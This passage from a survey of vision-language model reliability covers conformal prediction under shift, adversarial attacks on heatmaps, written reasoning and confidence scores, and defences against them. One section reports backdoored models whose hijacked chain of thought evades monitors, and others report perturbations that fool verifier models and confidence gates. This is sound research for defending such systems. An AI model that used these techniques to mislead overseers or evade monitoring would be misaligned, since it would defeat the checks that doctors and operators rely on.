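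Two further conditions make this difficult for medical images. First, the relation between input and answer has to stay the same, so that a given film carries the same chance of pneumonia at both hospitals. This may well not hold where pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than at the other, as in the data of Zech and colleagues. Second, the new images must be of kinds that occur in the calibration data. If the calibration data contains only photographs, for example, reweighting it cannot make it represent sketches.

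Deliberate perturbations also break the guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, show that coverage drops sharply after changes too faint to see. The usual defence is again randomized smoothing. The original method, as described in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), averages each label's score over noisy copies of the image and rescales the average so that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can change it by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$. Raising the threshold by $\epsilon/\sigma$ then compensates for any attack of that size. However, the average must be estimated from a limited number of samples, and according to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), a version corrected for the sampling error often returns trivial sets, which exclude no labels.

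Zargarbashi and colleagues need only one noisy copy of each image. They calibrate on noisy images and apply the smoothing formula used earlier for heatmap certificates to the coverage rate. If coverage on clean images is $p$, an attack of length $r$ can reduce it to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a user who wants 90% coverage against attacks of length 0.25 should calibrate for 96.3%. For an attack of length 12.2, the required calibration level is so close to 100% that every set would contain every label.

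The coverage guarantee holds on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) also acknowledges that its certificates assume the attacker wants to push the correct label out of the set. An attacker could instead try to enlarge the sets. The guarantee would still hold, but the doctor would have long lists of possible diagnoses to work through.

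Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested conformal prediction on CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They calibrated on ImageNet photographs at a 90% target and tested on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Average coverage fell only to about 86% for all three models. CLIP's sets grew from 11.5 labels on photographs to 26.7 on sketches, so their size did register that something had changed. (These figures are for a score that adds up the probabilities of all labels at least as likely as the correct one. With the simpler score described above, coverage fell to between 77% and 84%.)

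Coverage in some classes was far below the average. Between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and in the worst class no set contained the correct label. With 50 sketches per class, chance alone would leave almost no class below 70% if the guarantee still held. A class's coverage correlated strongly with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class (0.70 for CLIP) but only weakly with its accuracy on photographs of it (0.14), so someone with only the photographs could not have predicted which classes would fail. Larger models were more accurate overall but left about the same share of classes below 70%.

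Several repairs helped the average and did nothing for the worst class. The figures here are for CLIP on sketches:

| Method | Data from the new domain | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | none | 0.86 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| Separate threshold per class, set on photographs | none | 0.87 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
| Thresholds shared by similar classes | none | 0.83 | 0.00 | 29.6 |
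| Conf-OT, which realigns old and new scores | unlabelled sketches | 0.90 | 0.00 | 27.9 |
| Separate threshold per class, set on sketches | labelled sketches | 0.91 | 0.75 | 39.2 |

Only labelled sketches of every class improved coverage much, and a user facing an unexpected shift is least likely to have those. Even 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in all, raised the worst class's coverage to only about 53%. Setting a higher coverage target from the start was no substitute. At a target of 99.9%, coverage for CLIP's worst class reached 31%, with an average of 453 labels in each prediction set.

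Sharma and Dutta also tried using set size as a confidence gate. When they kept only the sketches for which CLIP returned five labels or fewer, 88% of the sets contained the correct label, but the gate sent more than half of the sketches to a person. The theorem doesn't guarantee the 88% measured on these sketches, because selecting images by the model's output changes the population the guarantee covers.

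## Attack experiments on heatmaps and written explanations

### Early attacks on image classifiers

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, a 2017 preprint, that an attacker can greatly distort an image's heatmap without changing the predicted class, using changes to the image too small for a person to see. Dombrowski and colleagues later made the heatmap match one the attacker chose, and traced the problem to curvature.

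Two other studies altered the model rather than the input. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained image classifiers so that Grad-CAM and similar methods drew misleading heatmaps, with little loss of accuracy. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods explain an answer by running the model on many altered copies of the input, which look unlike real data. A dishonest developer can therefore wrap the model in software that recognises these copies and treats them differently. For example, a lender's model could reject real applicants because of their race but judge the altered copies by income, and the explanation would then name income.

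Anyone who can alter an image before it reaches the model could try the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. The attacks by Heo and Slack require control of the model or the software around it, so the likely attacker is a developer or supplier.

### Moving CLIP's heatmaps

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, an ICML workshop paper, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP's patch-text heatmaps. Their attacker can change the image's pixels but not the model or the text. For a photograph of a bench, the attacker might pick the word "ground" and adjust the image until some patches match "ground" more closely, while keeping "bench" the best match for the whole image.

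They tested three CLIP models on photographs from ImageNet and two captioned-image datasets, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, and report that the predictions stayed the same. To measure how far a heatmap moved, they compared its highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap is 1 if the top patches did not change and 0 if the attack replaced all of them.

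| Photographs | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

An overlap of 0.5 means that two-thirds of the top patches stayed the same, because overlap is the number of shared patches divided by the number that appear in either map. If each map has ten top patches and they share seven, the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. On ImageNet, roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches were the same before and after the attack, and on Flickr30k roughly 84% to 93%. The paper's conclusion that an attacker can manipulate explanations "arbitrarily" goes well beyond these figures.

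Some of the heatmap movement might also occur without an attacker. The paper has no random-noise baseline, so it is unclear how far random noise of the same size would move the heatmaps. The paper does compare its attack with standard attacks on the label, but it gives those a pixel budget of 128/255 and its own attack only 4/255. The standard attacks changed the label and, in every case, also moved the heatmap further than the paper's attack did. A fairer test would have given both the same budget.

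Another experiment removed parts of the attack to find out which ones mattered. The heatmap moved more without the part designed to move it, with an overlap of 0.72 compared with 0.79 for the full attack. The paper's text describes the opposite result. The reduced version still pushed every patch towards the attacker's word, which may explain why it worked so well.

For most tests, the paper also gives only indirect evidence that the predictions stayed the same. It reports the largest change in any label's probability, which was at most 0.004, instead of the share of images that kept their label. In the comparison with standard attacks, however, a change of 0.0014 was enough to flip a label.

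Even a large shift in these heatmaps would be hard to interpret. An attacker can move the patch vectors behind the heatmap without much effect on the whole-image vector that decides the label, so the model may still be relying on the same evidence as before. Li and colleagues also found that raw maps of this kind tend to highlight the background, which makes them doubtful even without an attack. The paper defines overlap on the map for "a target concept", which seems to mean the attacker's word, but a person checking the answer "bench" would normally look at the map for "bench".

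Babadi and Karimipour call the setting grey-box, meaning the attacker has only partial access to the model. But the attack needs gradients, and computing them usually requires a copy of the model. Anyone can download CLIP, because OpenAI published its weights, but an outsider attacking a hospital's private model would have to prepare the image on a public model and hope the effect transferred. In their transfer tests, the overlap was between 0.44 and 0.58 on the model used to prepare the attack and between 0.59 and 0.86 on the other two. Images prepared on ViT-B/32 transferred best, and those prepared on ViT-L/14 transferred worst. The paper also shows pictures in which heatmaps from RISE and two other methods move, but gives no measurements for them.

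The experiments suggest that someone with a copy of CLIP can noticeably disturb its patch heatmaps on some kinds of photograph. None of the images were medical, so the experiments don't show that an attacker could steer a radiologist away from a diseased lung, the paper's opening example.

### Changing the written reasons

NLX-GPT is a VLM that names the activity in a photograph and writes a sentence to justify its answer. *Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations* (Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, 2023) describes an attack on this model that uses only its outputs. The attacker may recolour the picture or apply photo filters, leaving skin and other sensitive areas unchanged, and tries different edits until one succeeds. The attack sets no limit on pixel changes, so the edits can be plainly visible, but the picture should still look natural.

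The attacks were tested on 1,829 photographs that the model had classified correctly. They changed the model's stated reason while keeping its predicted activity for up to 77.5% of the photographs, and changed the activity while keeping the reason for up to 64.6%. Random edits achieved the second goal about 22% of the time, so searching for effective edits helped. When the attacker also had to keep the picture similar to the original, success fell to about half for either goal. Two reasons counted as different if a language model's similarity score for them was below 0.85, a threshold based on ratings by eleven people.

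The lower figure is more damaging to the model's explanations. If the model gives nearly the same reason for two different activities, that reason can't have determined which one it chose. A new reason for the same activity, however, may be accurate, as a shifted heatmap may be, and one answer may have several good reasons.

Reasoning written before the answer could behave differently, because the answer can depend on it. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this on three open models of the time: MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, but could not change the question. All the questions were multiple choice, and the models had answered them correctly with written reasoning before the attack.

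In the simplest version, the attacker targeted only the answer letter. LLaVA's accuracy on everyday photographs fell to 0.7% when it answered directly and to 36.2% when it reasoned first. Reasoning gave some protection, apparently because the attacker had to disrupt both the reasoning and the answer. When the attack succeeded, the written reasoning changed in 84% of cases for OpenFlamingo, 98% for LLaVA and 100% for MiniGPT4, even though the attacker did not target it.

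Wang and colleagues also attacked the reasoning directly and examined 100 examples from each model by hand. The answer usually changed when the attack altered a detail needed to reach it, but usually stayed the same when only incidental wording changed. This suggests that the answer may depend on the reasoning, but the damaged image could also have affected each separately, since nobody edited the reasoning while leaving the image alone.

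Their most effective attack made the models skip the reasoning and give a wrong answer, even though the prompt asked for reasons. LLaVA's accuracy fell to 12.0%. A simple check that treated missing reasoning as a sign of attack raised many false alarms because the models also skipped the reasoning on easy images.

*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that visual chain of thought, in which intermediate reasoning steps use information from the image, made models more accurate but also more sensitive to image perturbations.

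### Misleading text with an untouched image

An attacker may find it easier to change the text around an image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026, accepted at ICML) studied five open models, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The questions covered simple matters such as counting and the positions of objects. The researchers left the image and question unchanged and added either a false caption or the opening of a false line of reasoning, which the model had to continue.

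Both additions lowered accuracy substantially. Adding a short disclaimer such as "but I could be wrong" after the false caption restored some of the lost accuracy, so the models could still use the image. Offering "I'm not sure" as an extra answer didn't help. After a false opening to the reasoning, the models chose that option only 1% to 8% of the time on average, and accuracy generally fell further.

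Zhao and colleagues then used another language model to check whether the conclusion of the written reasoning matched the final answer. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two other language models. Zhao and colleagues call matching reasoning "faithful", but acknowledge that the word usually means something stronger. A mismatch is more informative than a match, because reasoning that concludes "left" can hardly fully explain why the model answered "right".

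The models that best resisted the misleading text were also the ones whose reasoning and answers disagreed most often. After a false start, they might continue the false reasoning to its end and still give the correct answer. Less resistant models followed the reasoning to the wrong answer. This is worse for a reader because the reasoning supports the wrong answer, whereas a mismatch would at least prompt a second look.

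A further test suggests that much of the reasoning had little effect on accuracy. The researchers replaced it with a sentence containing no information, for five models on five sets of questions. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points in 23 of the 25 combinations and rose by 5 to 6 points in the other two. The models were less certain of their answers without the reasoning, so it raised their confidence without generally improving their accuracy. This makes it a poor basis for trusting either the confidence or the answers.

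A model's certainty on the original question also poorly predicted which of its correct answers would stay correct when it was given a false caption, with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.71.

To find out how the disagreement arises, Zhao and colleagues trained the base model themselves and tested it throughout. Accuracy rose during training, while agreement between reasoning and answer generally declined. Adding true and false captions to the training questions made the model much more resistant to false captions but did not stop this decline. Rewarding the model only when its answer was correct and matched its reasoning preserved agreement. But when the researchers combined the two measures, the model learned to follow the helpful captions, which earned the full reward, instead of learning to tell true captions from false ones. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only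 in their random starting point.

Four closed models from OpenAI and Google resisted misleading text better than the open models did, and their reasoning matched their answers more often. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the researchers could force the open models to continue a false line of reasoning but could only instruct the closed ones to. Still, the closed models also did better with false captions, where the method was the same for both groups. The decline in agreement may therefore result from how the open models were trained and not be an unavoidable consequence of robustness.

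### Whether the explanation gives the attack away

A doctor who receives an attacked X-ray has no clean copy to compare it with, so they can't know that the explanation has changed. They can only check whether the explanation fits the answer and whether it fits the image.

Ordinary attacks often leave an explanation that doesn't match the model's answer. In *JECA^2*, Qian (2026) studied VLMs that judge whether a photograph is genuine and explain their verdict. In the main experiment, the attacker tried to make a model called SIDA accept doctored photographs. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanations supported the new verdict of "real". After two standard attacks on the image, the average ratings were only 2.05 and 2.31, because many explanations still mentioned signs of tampering, such as odd edges or textures, which would have given a reviewer good reason to investigate.

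Qian then designed an attack to remove this contradiction. It changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 and pushed the model's Grad-CAM heatmap away from the doctored area. It also altered the internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the system itself. The attack changed the verdict for 87.2% of the doctored photographs that the model had originally caught. In these cases the verdict, heatmap and text now agreed, and the explanations averaged 4.15 for consistency. Without access to the prompt, the attack still changed 80.3% of the verdicts, but the paper gives no consistency rating for that version. GPT-4 produced all the ratings, and no people checked them.

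*Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026) shows similar cases where a model labeled altered forgeries as real and described the manipulated regions as having "appropriate textures". These are selected examples, so they show that such agreement is possible but not how common it is.

An attacker may not need to try to make a model's explanation match its changed answer. When Baia and colleagues used photo filters to target only the predicted activity, the stated reason also changed in about 66% of successful cases. If the new reason fits the new activity, comparing the two reveals no inconsistency.

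Readers can catch more errors by comparing the explanation with the image. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model described an altered picture of a panda as a black-and-white photograph of a bison, a mistake that anyone who looked at the picture would spot. An error about a faint shadow on an X-ray is much harder to notice, and a doctor who could reliably notice it might not need the model's explanation.

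Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, measured how much seeing the image helps in detecting hijacked reasoning. As in the work of Heo and colleagues, the attacker tampered with the model during training so that a particular visual pattern triggers a wrong answer. The model begins with sensible reasoning about the picture, then writes something like "Wait, let me think" and argues its way to the attacker's answer. Models often correct themselves this way, so the text can look harmless.

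The researchers gave the output to automated monitors set to falsely flag about 5% of normal outputs. A language model that read only the question and the reasoning caught between 50% and 74% of the attacks, depending on the attack and the set of questions. A VLM that also had the image caught between 63% and 99%. Many attacks can therefore be detected from the written reasoning, but detection is far more reliable when the monitor can check that reasoning against the image.

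They also propose a detector that ignores the meaning of the text. An ordinary model is usually uncertain about some of the words leading up to a change of answer. A tampered model changes its answer with almost no uncertainty, using phrases it learned in training. The detector looks for large changes of answer that depend on the image and come with too little uncertainty. It ranked tampered outputs above normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.993 on the question types used for the attack and 0.979 on others. It needs the model's token probabilities and 50 clean examples. An attacker who controls the training could perhaps weaken the signal by teaching the model to be less certain before it changes its answer.

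Finally, an attack may leave the explanation unchanged. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes altered images that made Qwen2.5-VL-7B assign nearly all its probability to the attacker's short caption when the model was given the caption's preceding words at each step. When the model wrote freely, its description of the image barely changed. The attack had clearly affected the model's internal processing, but a reader would have seen no sign of it. A normal description is therefore weak evidence that nobody has altered the image.

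### Defences

Two recent defences train a model to keep both its answers and its heatmaps steady. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack each image while training an image classifier, and penalise the classifier if its answer or its Grad-CAM heatmap changes. They also penalise heatmaps that stray from a reference region, since a steady heatmap can still be in the wrong place. They report a 37% improvement in accuracy under attack over competing methods, with 16% more training time.

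Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, applied a related idea to CLIP. They noticed that attacking only the image also changes which words in the label appear to matter. Their method keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional inputs, penalising differences between the clean and attacked versions of both the image map and the word map. On 11 image datasets, it balanced ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack better than earlier methods.

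Both studies trained models against attacks designed to change the label. An attacker who wants to mislead a person about why a model gave a correct answer would instead keep the label and shift the heatmap, as Babadi and Karimipour did. Training against attacks on the label may not prepare a model for that. The main results of both papers are accuracies, which do not show whether the heatmaps would withstand an attacker who knew about the penalty and targeted the heatmap directly.

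A penalty on heatmaps could also improve the heatmaps without improving the model, as the retrained classifiers of Heo and colleagues suggest. A model trained to produce steady heatmaps over the lungs might still use the hospital's marker.

Qian tested several defences against the attack on photograph checkers. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 87.2% to 66.8%, and a method that checks whether image and text agree reduced it to 60.4%. Cleaning the image before running that check reduced the rate to 47.8%, but took 16 times as much computation. Qian prepared the attacked images without accounting for the defences, so an attacker who knew which defence was in use could probably do better.

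## Attack experiments on confidence scores

### Early attacks on image classifiers

An attacker can change a model's confidence score without changing its answer, so that people reject right answers and accept wrong ones. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes such an attack on image classifiers. The attack moved each correctly classified image towards the boundary with another class, which lowered the classifier's confidence, and moved each misclassified image further from the boundary, which raised it. No image crossed a boundary, so accuracy did not change.

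One of the attacked classifiers, EfficientNet-B0, labels about 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels, and almost all of the classifier's 20% most confident answers were then wrong. The error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds, rose from 7% to 55%. Random scores would have given about 22%, the classifier's overall error rate, so a user would have done far better to ignore the confidence scores.

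*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extended the attack to models that label every pixel of an image. It found ensembles of networks the least robust of the methods it tested, although Galil and El-Yaniv had found them more robust than a single network. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) included a version that gives each image a random confidence target. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), this version does less damage but is harder to notice, because the scores keep a natural-looking spread.

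### Keeping every word of a VLM's answer

Because a VLM's answer may be several words long, unlike a classifier's single label, Khanmohammadi and colleagues required the whole answer to stay the same. They let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8/255. These changes were small but sometimes visible on close inspection. They then saved the result as an ordinary 8-bit image, ran the model again, and rejected the image if even one character of the answer differed. This check excluded only 41 of 12,000 questions.

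The experiments covered four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions about everyday photographs. GQA and VQAv2 have mostly short open answers, while POPE asks whether a given object is in the picture. For each model and question set, the AUROC of each confidence score was calculated from 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones.

They attacked seven internal confidence scores:

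- the probability of the answer's tokens
- a probe that reads the hidden state just before the answer begins
- a probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer
- two scores based on how stable the answer is when software disturbs the hidden states
- a score that combines the individual ones
- a probe restricted to a few hidden-state directions closely tied to the choice of answer

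The table gives the range of AUROC across the three question sets. The first two numeric columns use the median of the seven scores, and the last uses the median of the two ordinary probes.

| Model | No attack | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.72–0.80 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
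| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.73–0.77 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.36–0.43 |

An AUROC of 0.02 means that in 98 of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher confidence. The AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of model, question set and score. Random noise of the same size had a much smaller effect. For Gemma on GQA, it lowered the AUROC of the internal scores by at most 0.08, while the attack lowered the AUROC of the last-token probe by 0.73.

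An attacker can know in practice which answers are right. For example, someone who submits a photograph with an insurance claim knows whether the car is really damaged. With a copy of the model, that person can also check in advance whether it will answer correctly.

An attacker without this knowledge can use the model's original confidence as a guide, lowering high scores and raising low ones. This does the most harm when the original confidence score is good. For InternVL on GQA, the attack lowered the before-answer probe's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.29, while a complete reversal of the ranking would have lowered it to 0.19. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report this attack only for the two ordinary probes, because it needs a separate set of clean images to determine which scores count as high.

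The main results leave out stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers. For Gemma on GQA, both were close to useless even without an attack, with an AUROC of about 0.55. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks can badly distort stated confidence in text-only models. Agreement among repeated answers may well be vulnerable too, because it depends on the output probabilities, which the image attack can change considerably.

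### Whether the model itself has become less certain

When an altered image changes the confidence score but not the answer, the result is ambiguous in the same way as a changed heatmap. The score may be fragile, or the alteration may really have made the model less certain. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 55%, the answer is still "yes", but the model is much closer to answering "no", so a good confidence score should fall.

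Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with a limit on how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens could change. They capped the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, at 0.2 for each position in the answer. With only two possible answers, this cap would still allow the probability of "yes" to fall from 95% to 70%. The last-token probe stayed below chance for every model and question set, and the fall in AUROC was on average 62% as large as in the original attack.

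A cap of 0.05, which would allow a fall from 95% to about 85%, left 36% of the effect. With this cap, only four of the twelve combinations were below chance, three of them on Gemma. Much of the damage on the other models therefore depends on changes in the output probabilities.

The results for Gemma are the best evidence that an attacker can change a probe's score a great deal while hardly changing the model's behaviour. Gemma's probabilities are so sensitive that changing pixels by a single brightness level typically moves them by about 0.11. Under the 0.2 cap, its sampled answers differed from the originals no more than two sets of original samples differed from each other, yet 83% to 93% of the fall in AUROC remained.

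### Pairs with the same answer

In some of the pairs that AUROC compares, the two answers are identical, as when a model says "yes" to two POPE questions and is right about only one. The wording then gives no clue to which answer is right. In other pairs the wording may help, for example if the model's "no" answers are more reliable than its "yes" answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the AUROC under attack accordingly:

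$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs with identical answers, and the two terms on the right are the AUROC within each group. The formula is exact for any set of scores, because it only sorts the pairs into two groups before averaging.

It helps to explain the one combination in which the AUROC stayed above 0.5, the restricted probe on Molmo and POPE. Identical answers made up 52.5% of the pairs there, with an AUROC of 0.567, while the other pairs had 0.467:

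$$0.525 \times 0.567 + 0.475 \times 0.467 = 0.520.$$

For about 57% of the identical-answer pairs, the lowest score the attack found for the right answer was above the highest it found for the wrong one. This probe uses directions that help determine the answer, so the attack could not move the probe's score freely without risking a change of answer.

The same probe also withstood the attack with Molmo on VQAv2 when the answers were identical, with an AUROC of 0.514. But identical answers made up only 5% of the pairs. The attack reduced the AUROC on the rest to 0.236, so the overall AUROC was 0.250.

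The result on POPE is weak. The 95% confidence interval after the attack runs from 0.483 to 0.557, which includes chance, and the probe scored only 0.671 before the attack. A score based only on the wording of the answer would have reached about 0.59, and changing the image could not have affected it unless the answer also changed. In all 84 combinations, the attacked score did worse than this wording-only score.

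Long answers remove all identical pairs. When the researchers prompted or allowed the models to write longer answers, typically 25 to 97 tokens, token probability again fell below chance on all four models. The two ordinary probes fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 on Gemma and Molmo but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. Model size, answer length and several other properties did not explain the difference. This leaves some doubt about how well the short-answer results apply to longer texts such as radiology reports.

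### How a confidence gate can become worse than none

In *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) argue that a reliable confidence score is the only protection against a medical VLM that answers fluently while barely using the image. An attack on the score misleads the users who rely on it for that protection.

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers is right, and a gate accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and $b$ of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

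$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

The accuracy of the accepted answers is lower than $p$, the accuracy without a gate, whenever the gate accepts a larger share of the wrong answers ($b$) than of the right ones ($a$). This is true however rarely the model is wrong.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a gate that uses the combined score, with the threshold set to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images. The worst case was InternVL on POPE. Their percentages imply roughly these counts for 1,000 questions at the model's usual error rate:

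| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 895 | 105 | 89.5% |
| Gate, clean images | 260 | 10 | 96% |
| Gate, attacked images | 180 | 95 | 65% |

Under attack, the gate accepted about 20% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The researchers had prepared these images to change token probability, but the attack also made the combined score less reliable. In 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, using the gate was worse than using no gate. When the researchers attacked the combined score directly, this happened in all 12, and accuracy in the example fell to 43%.

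"Worse than no gate" refers to the accuracy of the accepted answers. The number of accepted errors fell slightly, from 105 to about 95, because a gate can only remove answers. But the hospital would be paying people to check more than 700 answers, nearly all of them right, while the gate approved most of the errors.

These figures also assume that the attacker alters every image and knows which answers are right. In the example, altering about a fifth of the images at random would make the gate no better than having no gate. An attacker targeting a single insurance claim or scan would barely change the average, so nobody monitoring it would notice.

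A confidence gate may be easier to overload than to deceive. *GateDrain* (2026) studied systems in which a small model on a device passes its uncertain cases to a larger model in the cloud. An attacker with full access lowered the small model's confidence so that nearly all requests went to the cloud. Attackers with less access also raised the load considerably.

### Attempts to build a sturdier score

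Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained new probes with a penalty for changes in the confidence score under attack. On Gemma and POPE, the lightest penalty gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 on attacked ones. The heaviest penalty raised the AUROC on attacked images to 0.385 but lowered it on clean images to 0.629. A probe cannot alter the hidden states it reads, so it can become steadier only by ignoring the directions in which an attacker can shift them. Those directions also carry much of the information about whether the answer is right.

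The success criteria, set before the experiment, required a probe to keep its AUROC above 0.55 under attack and to beat the wording-only score on clean images. No probe did both. The closest, on LLaVA and POPE, averaged 0.536 under attack and 0.755 without it, so it failed fairly narrowly. The experiment did not include retraining the VLMs themselves, which might work better because it could change the hidden states. Robust conformal prediction does not solve the problem either, since it guarantees that a set contains the right answer, but not that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

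Saving the image as a JPEG at quality 50 shrank the range over which the attack could move the before-answer probe's score to between 38% and 76% of its original size, but it also changed 3% to 36% of the model's answers. The attacker in this test did not prepare for the compression.

An attack can be much more effective when it is designed to account for the defense. Averaging the confidence score over noisy copies of the image seemed to work well for LLaVA on GQA, with an AUROC of 0.784 under an attack that ignored the averaging. An attack that accounted for it reduced the AUROC to 0.200.

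### Asking a second model

A hospital could instead give the image, question and answer to a separate VLM and ask whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 12 pairings of an answering model and a verifier. In three, a technical mismatch weakened the strongest attack, so the table gives averages for the other nine:

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
|---|---|
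| No attack | 0.69 |
| None, attacks only the answering model | 0.59 |
| Can see whether the verifier accepts an answer | 0.62 |
| Can see the verifier's confidence score | 0.50 |
| Full access | 0.22 |

Even without access to the verifier, the attacker removed about half of its advantage over chance. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers calculated the worst case. For each image, they used whichever available version hurt the verifier most, so harmless fluctuations in its score also lowered its result. Still, the verifier did much better than the answering model's internal score, which had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same images.

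An attacker who could see the verifier's confidence scores, but had no copy of the verifier, reduced its performance to chance with at most 600 queries per image. A hospital could make this harder by hiding the scores and limiting queries. A stronger verifier also helps, because fewer of its judgements are close enough to the threshold for a small change in the image to reverse them.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in VLMs that rate the quality or safety of images. Small perturbations raised their ratings, and some also worked on other judges.

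### Attackers without a copy of the model

The attack on a VLM's internal confidence needs full access to that model. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues used Gemma or LLaVA to create the altered images, the AUROC of token probability fell by 0.44 to 0.76 on the same model but by at most about 0.05 on any other. No single perturbation worked for every image. The main risk is therefore to organisations that use openly available models.

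The earlier work on classifiers gives some reason for caution about this limit. Galil and El-Yaniv prepared images on ten ResNet-50 networks and used them to attack other classifiers, knowing only the true label and the label the target had chosen. With a larger pixel budget, the attack still raised EfficientNet's error rate, averaged over all thresholds, from 7% to 30%, which is worse than random scores would have given. The classifiers had all learned the same task from the same photographs, which probably made transfer easier than it would be between VLMs from different developers. But Galil and El-Yaniv used ten models to prepare each image, whereas Khanmohammadi and colleagues used one, and an attack prepared on several VLMs might transfer better.

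## Confidence on degraded and unfamiliar images

Confidence scores can mislead people even when no one is attacking the model. Fog, poor light or an unfamiliar type of image can make a model's answers less accurate, and a confidence gate helps then only if the model's confidence falls too.

### From image classifiers to commercial VLMs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of several methods of producing confidence scores for image classifiers. It tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortion grew. Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original,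 so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. However, few developers could afford to train five copies of a large VLM.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three commercial VLMs that have since been superseded, to state their confidence in answers about images with added noise, blur or JPEG compression. On 36 fairly easy questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy at every severity and stayed roughly level as accuracy fell slightly. The gap widened more clearly on 29 harder questions. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified an ear tag with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise to the image, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

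With so few questions, a single answer can shift accuracy by about three points. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the models sometimes declined to answer about badly damaged images and the researchers left those cases out of both accuracy and ECE. GPT-4 Vision refused blurred images most often and also had the lowest ECE on them. Refusing is sensible, but it means the model was scored on an easier set of images.

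The closest test of 2026 commercial models measures something slightly different, namely how well models predict their own drop in accuracy on degraded images. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) showed each model three example questions with degraded images, asked how many of 100 similar questions it would get right, and compared the predicted drop with the real one. They used the average drop of other models as a baseline prediction. Under blur, compression, occlusion and noise, the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 2 and 3 points less accurate than this baseline, while those of 25 open models were 15 points less accurate on average.

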